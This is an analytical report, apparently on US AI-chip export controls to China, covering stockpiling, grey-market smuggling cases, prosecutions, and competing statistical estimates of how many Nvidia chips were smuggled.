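In a September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. They did not think this would hold Huawei back much, because SMIC would have expanded enough to replace TSMC. They expected the foreign HBM to run out sooner, around the end of 2025, and the Chinese supply to be too small to replace it. Epoch AI also concluded in its 2026 report on Huawei that growth in Chinese memory production would not close the gap in chip numbers.

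### How long a stock delays a ban

A stock covers a buyer until it has used up the difference between its needs and its remaining supply:

delay = stock ÷ (annual needs − annual supply from elsewhere)

If a company needs 100,000 chips a year and can still buy 40,000 domestic ones, a reserve of 60,000 covers the shortfall for one year. If it can buy 70,000 domestic chips a year, the same reserve lasts two years. The reserve gives domestic factories time to expand, and their extra output makes the reserve last longer.

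Huawei's production shows how stockpiling can delay the effect of export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, the first year of the HBM controls. They expected a sharp fall in 2026 without new foreign memory. The increase in 2025 does not show that the controls failed, since Huawei was still using memory it had bought before they took effect.

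Companies can also make a stockpile last longer by changing how they use it. Tencent planned in 2023 to reserve its H800s for training and move much of its inference to weaker chips, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). In May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, Lau said Tencent had a strong stockpile and could train its models on smaller clusters than American companies used. He expected its high-end chips to last for a few more generations of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*.

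The chip shortage affected Tencent's cloud customers before its own researchers. Lau had warned in 2023 that the ban would reduce the computing power Tencent could rent out. Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* reports that in November 2025 he said the company had enough chips for internal use, but that its cloud revenue would be growing faster without the shortage. A company's statement that it has enough chips for its model can therefore be true while a ban is already limiting the rest of its business.

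### What happens when sales resume

A buyer with a year's supply in its warehouse has little reason to order more of the same chip when a ban ends. Sales should therefore be low after controls are relaxed, until buyers have used up their stocks or better chips have made those stocks obsolete.

The H20 seems at first to be a clear case of buying ahead of a ban. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to allow sales again, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. That is around 4,000 chips. Li (2025) reports in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* that Tencent told analysts in August it had enough chips to train and upgrade its existing models.

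But the stock was too small to explain such a collapse. An excess of 200,000 H20s would have lasted less than three months at the 2024 pace of buying, and the ban lasted about three months. The better explanation is that Beijing discouraged and then restricted the imports. Patel and colleagues did not believe reports that Chinese companies had lost interest in the H20, and attributed them to government pressure. The stockpile may have made it easier for the companies to comply.

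Demand for newer chips stayed high, with orders for more than 2 million H200s. All the A800s, H800s and H20s that China received up to April 2025 total about 378,000 H100e, less than a fifth of those orders. Even if all of them had been unused, they could have replaced only a small part of the H200s that companies wanted for training.

The comparison is less clear for inference. The H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, so 1.5 million H20s could do as much memory-limited work as 1.25 million H200s. Most of the H20s were probably already in use, given the shortage in Tencent's cloud business. In 2026, *A big lesson of my China visit*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, still described Chinese AI companies as held back by a lack of computing power.

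Spending also kept rising. Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, compared with roughly 79 billion in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. That figure covers much besides Nvidia chips, but Tencent had also planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, described in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, could not replace further purchases because Beijing had not let them into the mainland.

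Stockpiling a chip therefore seems to reduce later sales of that chip for a few months, but to have little effect on sales of a much better one. Estimates of how much a looser licence would add to sales should account for existing stocks if the licence covers an old chip like the H20, though the correction would be small for the H200 or a Blackwell chip.

### Notice periods and reversals

When a rule is announced in advance, buyers know when it will start, and holding stock until then costs them almost nothing. If they are sure that a ban will start in four weeks, they should buy everything they expect to need for the next two or three years, as far as their money and the available supply allow. Buyers did this with HBM, and Patel and colleagues blame the American government and the press for giving them months of warning. They describe the same problem with chipmaking equipment, where Japan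 and the Netherlands often follow American controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies order years' worth of machines in the meantime.

Buyers also stockpile against rules that are never imposed. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, bought years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on a list of restricted companies. Washington did not list it, and CXMT could use the tools to expand.

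A rule that takes effect immediately prevents a final surge of buying, as in October 2023, when Nvidia lost most of the month it had hoped to use for deliveries. It does not prevent buying before any announcement. Chinese companies began preparing for the H20 ban months ahead, without an official date. BIS can keep a rule's date secret, but it is much harder to hide that officials are considering one, especially when they have already restricted the two previous chips designed for the same market.

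Frequent changes in government policy can both reduce and increase stockpiling. Buyers who expect a ban to last only a year should need at most a year's reserve, less than they would hold before a permanent ban. But once the ban is lifted, it may return, so they have to buy while they can. Beijing was weighing its own import limits when Washington allowed the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Because either government could close the market, buyers had more reason to order early. Some of the 2 million H200s may have been meant as a reserve.

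Companies cannot stockpile rented computing power, so longer notice of the November 2026 remote-access rule would have made little difference. They can sign long leases in advance, but the data centre's owner keeps the chips, and a later rule can cut off access. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported Lau as saying that Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power no matter when they had started leasing it. He expected the rule to slow the training of Tencent's next model. Eighteen months earlier, he had told investors that Tencent's stockpile would last for several generations.

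## How the grey market works and how it responds to the rules

In most of the known smuggling cases, a server maker sold Nvidia chips to what looked like a lawful customer, and traders then sent the chips on to China. These chips supply China's grey market, where prices reflect how scarce lawful chips are. At the end of October 2026, dealers' asking price for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times what it had been a year earlier, even though Washington had begun to allow H200 sales in the meantime.

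### From the manufacturer to the Chinese buyer

In a typical chain, a manufacturer sells servers to a company that claims to need them outside China, an intermediary in a third country receives them, a broker arranges the onward shipment, and a Chinese customer pays. One person may fill more than one of these roles. Diversion can happen long after the sale and in a country whose own laws do not forbid it.

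American prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, of running such a chain. They cite an order worth about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. The destination on the packing list was Kuala Lumpur, but prosecutors say one of Lui's associates soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. American sellers did not need a licence to ship such servers to Malaysia or Singapore at the time, so the sale would have looked legal to anyone who saw only its first stage.

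The money for smuggled chips often comes from China. In Operation Gatekeeper, a federal case in Texas, Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. The company had almost no assets, and Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). If these funders were the eventual buyers or their agents, they carried much of the risk that the chips would be seized.

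The manufacturer usually knows only its own customer. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". He added that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). During that time, neither an empty data centre nor a warehouse full of boxes shows whether chips have been diverted.

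Inspections can fail when inspectors are shown dummy servers. In August 2025, compliance staff at Supermicro, a California server maker, recorded a count of 2,107 servers that it had sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that brokers prepared the same deception for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

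Countries in the middle of the chain often have no law against the diversion itself. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its police instead look for buyers who lied to their suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) reports that police had charged four people and four companies by July 2026. They charged a fifth person and two more companies in November. To prove that a buyer lied, the police need records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. The ministry complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro and little help from American officials.

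### What prosecutors have proved

| Case | Period | Value | Admitted in court | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Alleged scheme from October 2023 | $2.5 billion of servers ordered in 2024 and 2025; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Broker Willy Sun pleaded guilty to four counts | Co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027; sales manager Steven Chang is at large |
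| Lui and Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million alleged | Nothing | Lui faces three charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160.8 million bought or sought; about $50 million reached China | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty | Prosecutors have charged two more men over related shipments |
| Megaspeed | Imports from 2022 to 2025 | $4.6 billion imported; no official figure for diversion | Nothing | Criminal investigation in progress, no charges announced |

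The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is the value of the servers that the company in Southeast Asia ordered. The specific amount that prosecutors allege was diverted, at least $510 million, covers only part of the period, according to AP. Some coverage treats the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled, which may be right but is not yet established. Sun's plea, reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, confirms a conspiracy but does not establish how many servers reached China or whether Liaw took part. Supermicro is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that investigators traced the servers through a Thai company to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

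The headline figure in Operation Gatekeeper is also much larger than the value of the chips that reached China. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of chips but paid only $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of them reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may be the largest case, but it is the least certain. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, cites $4.6 billion of imports and describes opaque ownership with possible links to China. A cloud company can lawfully use that many chips, including by renting them to Chinese customers, which was largely legal until late 2026. Investigators therefore have to establish where the machines are.

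Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks but no chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that much of it had continued to China. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of this. He also said that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia's staff to look in every box, and that Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

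On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to obtain American exports. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the department based the listing on a risk of diversion, not on a finding that diversion had happened. Singapore found too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations, but it is still investigating the company. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

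The Trump administration has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Some of the charges may fail. EconoTimes reviewed five of the prosecutions and found that a judge had excluded key evidence in one of them.

### What the grey-market price pays for

A smuggler has to earn back the cost of any shipments that officials seize, as well as the cost of the chips and of the people who move them. The trade breaks even at:

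price = (lawful price + middlemen and transport) ÷ (1 − share of shipments lost)

Suppose a server costs $300,000 to buy lawfully, and middlemen and transport add $50,000. If the smuggler loses a tenth of the shipments, the break-even price is about $389,000, roughly 30% above the lawful price. The people involved will also want to be paid for the risk of prison.

Nvidia does not service smuggled machines, so a dealer who promises repairs has to add their cost to the price. Without such a promise, a buyer should be willing to pay less. The missing warranty can therefore explain a premium only when someone other than Nvidia promises repairs.

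Anything a buyer pays above the cost of smuggling a server is profit for the seller. This profit would shrink if traders could easily bring in more servers, so a large profit that lasts suggests that servers are scarce.

In late 2025, a smuggled eight-chip H200 module cost only about 17% more than Nvidia planned to charge. At that premium, a trader who paid Nvidia's planned price and had no other costs would lose money if more than 15% of shipments never arrived. Unless traders could buy the modules for less, they must have thought seizure fairly unlikely.

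By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At that price, the trader in the example above could lose 61% of shipments and still break even. Average losses are unlikely to be that high. Hsu delivered only about a third of the chips he bought or tried to buy, but his case is one that investigators uncovered, and he had paid for few chips beyond those he delivered. Scarcity therefore probably explains most of the price increase since 2025, although the prosecutions of 2026 may also have made traders more cautious.

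Chinese policy was responsible for much of the scarcity. Washington still banned sales of the H200 to China in October 2025, but a year later it was allowing them to approved customers. These licences lower the grey-market price only if the chips reach their buyers, and Beijing would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 of the chips each.

Three of CNA's sources said intermediaries had brought small quantities of H200s into mainland China by indirect routes. Some of these may be chips that Washington licensed but Beijing did not admit. Such chips would belong to the grey market even if exporting them broke no American law.

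Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US still bans from sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan ($3 million). If these had eight B300s each, they cost about 1 million yuan per H100-equivalent, compared with 750,000 for the H200. In legal markets, the B300 is cheaper than the H200 for the same training power. Chinese buyers therefore seem to be paying extra for chips they cannot legally import at all, although they may also value the B300's larger memory or lower electricity use.

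All the October prices come from one unnamed person, and they are asking prices, not prices from completed sales. A server also contains processors, ordinary memory and network equipment, so its price is not directly comparable with a module's.

Researchers need quantities as well as accurate prices to tell whether smuggling is growing, because the price can rise whether it grows or shrinks. Stricter enforcement raises smugglers' costs, so the price goes up and fewer chips arrive. A ban on a lawful substitute also pushes the price up, but it does so by increasing demand for smuggled chips, so more of them arrive.

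### The H20 ban of April to July 2025

The H20 ban is the best test of the second effect, because it removed the main lawful chip for about three months. The Financial Times traced more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips to that period. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The Financial Times may have counted some of the same servers, so the two figures can't be added together.

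The Supermicro figure suggests a sudden increase. The company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers over two years, an average of about $100 million a month. The alleged diversions during those few weeks came to about five times that monthly average. But prosecutors may have singled out these weeks because they had the best evidence for them, and servers that left for China in May could have been ordered long before the H20 ban.

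The traders had another reason to hurry. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of Southeast Asia, was due to apply from 15 May 2025, and BIS announced only days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. Anyone who used the region as a route to China had good reason to buy and ship before that date, whether or not the H20 was available. Smugglers who did so would have been buying ahead of new limits, as Chinese companies do before a ban.

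New chips complicate the comparison further. Nvidia was increasing its deliveries of Blackwell chips in the spring of 2025, and Sun and the others allegedly diverted chips that included the B200, an early Blackwell model. The B300, a later one, does about 17 times as much arithmetic as an H20. A company that wanted Blackwell chips to train a model would have wanted them even if it could buy H20s, so smuggling would probably have increased that spring even without the H20 ban.

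Chinese companies could buy H20s legally for much of 2024, but that had not prevented smuggling of better chips either. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies that year as part of Lui's scheme. Hsu made his first sale, of $10.8 million of chips, late that year.

After Washington agreed in July to allow the H20 again, Chinese distributors told the Financial Times that sales of smuggled chips had fallen noticeably, though they gave no figures. New supplies of the H20 can't have caused much of the fall, because Nvidia sold very few of them in the following quarter, but buyers may have held back because they expected H20s to arrive. Sellers may also have become more careful after BIS officials inspected Megaspeed on 24 June and Nvidia stopped selling to it that month.

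Whatever caused the fall, the trade continued. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. According to EconoTimes, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. The H20 could not have replaced these servers for training.

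At the 2024 pace, Chinese buyers would have bought about 250,000 H20 chips, worth roughly $3 billion, during the three months of the ban. If the ban caused all the smuggling that the Financial Times traced, smuggled chips replaced about a third of that spending. The real share was probably smaller because much of the smuggling would have happened anyway, although the newspaper could not trace every shipment. The episode makes it plausible that banning a lawful chip increases smuggling, but it does not show by how much.

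### Whether smuggling pays

After the Supermicro indictment, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", saying that it does not support smuggled systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". After Lui's arrest, it said that smuggling loses "legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit.

For a broker who goes to prison, this may well be true. Sun admitted to a conspiracy that carries up to 20 years, and a court will sentence him in September 2027. But sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court gave one defendant a year and a day. At the October 2026 price, the smuggler in the example above would make $550,000 on each server that arrived. For someone with dozens of servers to sell, only a high chance of arrest or a long sentence would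 outweigh that.

The economic claim is even harder to defend for Chinese customers. American courts can rarely reach them, and they have kept buying as the price has risen. Paying three times the old price for a server may still be worthwhile if the alternative is to delay a model. Their willingness to pay is also evidence against the technical claim, since few companies would spend $900,000 on a machine they did not expect to keep working without Nvidia's help.

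Manufacturers are paid at the first sale, whether or not the chips later go to China, so they lose little from diversion unless the government punishes them or restricts their other exports. This does not mean that Nvidia or Supermicro wanted the diversion, and both say they comply with the rules.

Huang has since conceded that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the senators (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having earlier denied that there was any evidence of smuggling (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

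Enforcement has become more active but has often been slow. The alleged Supermicro scheme had been running for well over two years when prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the department blacklisted it 17 months later.

Trade diplomacy seems to have caused some of the delay in blacklisting companies. Before the Megaspeed decision, the department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Washington was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The risk to a smuggler can therefore rise or fall while the export rules stay the same.

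Traders can also change their routes. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The American licence rule of November 2026 covers five transit countries, including Malaysia but not Vietnam or India. An increase in chip shipments through Vietnam or India would be an early sign that the rule had only moved the trade.

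## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The cases that prosecutors and journalists have described account for less than half of the central estimate, and courts have confirmed little of that amount. The rest is Epoch AI's estimate of unreported smuggling.

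The main estimates begin in 2024. Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023, so they had less reason to smuggle before then. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the policy institute IAPS, said smuggling was happening only "to a limited extent".

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Its diversion estimate starts from chips that left lawful trade outside China, and its resale estimate starts from the traders who sell chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

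### Adding up the known cases

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power, and both are uncertain. The Supermicro figure covers all $2.5 billion of servers that the company in Southeast Asia ordered, although prosecutors specify only $510 million of diversions. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China, because prosecutors also say in the indictment that most did. The Megaspeed figure is the number of chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit, and anywhere from none to all of them may have gone to China.

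Epoch AI then takes off a further 20% or so for reports that are false or exaggerated. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light:

smuggled computing power = alleged computing power × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

A simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation uses the middle of each range. Three quarters of the Supermicro servers come to 106,000 H100e, and half of the missing Megaspeed chips come to 55,000. Adding the 30,000 from the smaller cases gives 191,000, and subtracting 20% leaves 153,000. Dividing that by the middle value for the detection rate, about 25%, gives a total of 612,000. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a diversion estimate of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

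### How much investigators miss

Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies of other hidden crimes, which put detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It chose a higher rate than is usual for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%.

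| Detection rate | Total in the simplified version (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The detection rate alone can change the total eightfold, which accounts for most of the width of Epoch AI's interval. Low rates have the most effect, since halving the rate from 80 to 40% adds 191,000 H100e, while halving it from 20 to 10% adds 765,000. Changing the rate's upper limit from 80 to 60% therefore makes little difference.

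Nvidia gives a much lower figure. In October 2026 it said that governments, researchers and journalists had all found insignificant diversion, "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be true of the court cases. The $510 million in the Supermicro indictment comes to about 29,000 H100e, or 0.15% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world. But court cases would show the full amount only if all smuggling were detected and prosecuted. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, which contradicts Nvidia's claim that researchers have found insignificant diversion.

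Cases from the period have kept emerging since Epoch AI published its report in April 2026. Prosecutors charged Greg Lui of Earthmade in October over shipments from 2023 and 2024. In November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had sent a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Neither case was on Epoch AI's list, but both are small enough to be consistent with almost any detection rate in the range. The rack comes to about 180 H100e, and the $300 million of servers in Lui's case would contain about 12,000 H100s at $25,000 per chip.

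A much larger allegation concerns Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report that she helped arrange shipments of $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 240,000 banned chips that went to China. The report relies on two people who know her, and some of the chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* says the banned chips were mostly H100s and H200s, so they would come to nearly 240,000 H100e.

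These chips were smuggled before anyone reported them, so the earlier estimate of 612,000 H100e was already supposed to include them. After the 20% discount, they add 192,000 H100e to the 153,000 already counted. If the earlier estimate was right, the detection rate has therefore risen from 25% to 56%. Dividing the new count by 25% again would wrongly raise the total to 1.38 million. The total should rise only to the extent that the new case is larger than one would have expected among the undetected ones.

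The list can also shrink. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Without the Megaspeed chips, the simplified total falls from 612,000 to about 434,000.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The simplified version uses one value for each uncertain input. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value for each input from the range the researcher considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many times.

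One draw might have a detection rate of 15%, 85% of reports accurate, and 60% of the Supermicro servers and 20% of the missing Megaspeed chips reaching China. The total is then about 775,000 H100e. Another might have a detection rate of 50%, 75% of reports accurate, and 90% of the Supermicro servers and 80% of the missing Megaspeed chips reaching China. The total is then only about 369,000 H100e, even though more of the Supermicro servers and Megaspeed chips reach China.

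After thousands of draws, the researcher sorts the totals. The middle one is the median, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws. More draws make the result more stable, but they don't correct errors in the ranges the researcher chose. If the true detection rate were 5%, Epoch AI's interval would be too low however many draws it used.

### Counting the sellers

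Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the grey market. This method doesn't require an estimate of what share of diverted chips is detected.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. Each seller handles about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

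The geometric mean (the square root of the low end times the high end) is a suitable midpoint for ranges this lopsided. For 2024, it gives about 75 sellers with around 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 chips in all. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers, so the total is 118,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 144,000 chips.

This understates the effect of a few very large sellers. If sellers' volumes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1,565, the average seller handles about 2,700 chips. Seventy-five such sellers would bring the total to nearly 250,000. If all sellers have good and bad years together, 144,000 is the right median, but if their volumes are unrelated, the large sellers reliably pull the total up towards 250,000. Epoch AI allows for both kinds of variation, so its result falls in between.

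For the H20 ban of 2025, the ceiling rises to 40,000 chips a year per seller because of one company, Gate of the Era, which the Financial Times linked to almost $400 million of sales in about three months. Epoch AI converts the newspaper's total of $1 billion for those months into about 24,000 chips. At the same ratio, $400 million would be about 9,600 chips, or about 38,000 a year.

The resale method can overcount, because a server that one trader sells to another may appear in both traders' volumes, and sellers may advertise chips they do not have. It can also undercount, because a large company that arranges its own smuggling has no reason to advertise, and journalists are unlikely to find it. The resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

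### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averages draws from the two simulations, with more weight on diversion because that estimate is based on indictments with specific quantities. The median of the averaged draws is 660,000. This is higher than the roughly 600,000 that would come from averaging the two simulations' medians, 530,000 and 700,000, because both sets of draws include some very large totals.

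For example, suppose each of the two methods is equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, so both medians are 500,000. The averages of the nine possible pairs, in thousands, are 200, 350, 350, 500, 800, 800, 950, 950 and 1,400, and their median is 800. Any pair that includes 1.4 million averages at least 800,000, even if the other draw is 200,000, because 1.4 million is much further from 500,000 than 200,000 is.

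Averaging also narrows the range. In the example, each method gives 1.4 million a third of the time, but the average reaches it only a ninth of the time. The narrower range is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors, but they share some sources. Five of the cases on the diversion list are also on the resale list, and both methods depend on what journalists found. If journalists have missed a large channel entirely, both estimates are too low, and the interval should extend above 1.6 million.

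### Why the published estimates differ

The first widely used estimate, which covers only 2024, comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The report simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server makers and send part of them to China.

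CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards averaged about 400, which implied about 100,000 H100s on offer. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Traders can advertise chips they don't have and hope to obtain them once they find a buyer, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

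ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024 and arrived at 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | Not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Both years, chips | Not covered | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
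| 2025, H100e | Not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | Not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The chip counts and the CNAS figure in H100e are Epoch AI's conversions. Epoch AI's total of 378,000 chips for ChinaTalk is higher than the sum of the two years because the medians of skewed ranges generally don't add up to the median of the total.

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, because the two estimates assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The evidence supports a large Blackwell share. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after chip that spring, and the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s from April 2025.

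ChinaTalk's estimate for 2024, by contrast, is probably too high. It counts CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100e, on the grounds that smugglers would choose the best chips. But CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, each worth about 0.32 H100e. Using CNAS's mix of chips would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

The three estimates are not independent, so they do little to confirm one another. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and modelled its 2025 simulation on the CNAS approach. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and the number of chips each one sells. If the CNAS figure for chips per seller were double the true number, all three totals would be too high. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the best check on this because it starts from named cases. Epoch AI has added its results to its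 public dataset on chip ownership, so later studies that use the dataset will rest on the same assumptions.

ChinaTalk's revision also shows how little evidence supports each number. Its median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until the Supermicro charges became public. That single indictment led ChinaTalk to raise the lower bound of its range, which increased the median by 30%, to 312,000.

### What trade statistics add

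Customs data provide a check that does not depend on anyone discovering a smuggling ring. When goods move lawfully between two countries, both record them, and the two records should roughly match. But China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, according to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026).

Such a gap can have innocent causes. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a trader ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then sells it to a Chinese company, China counts an import from Taiwan and Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive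 in January, but neither of these effects could make one country's figure 75 times the other's.

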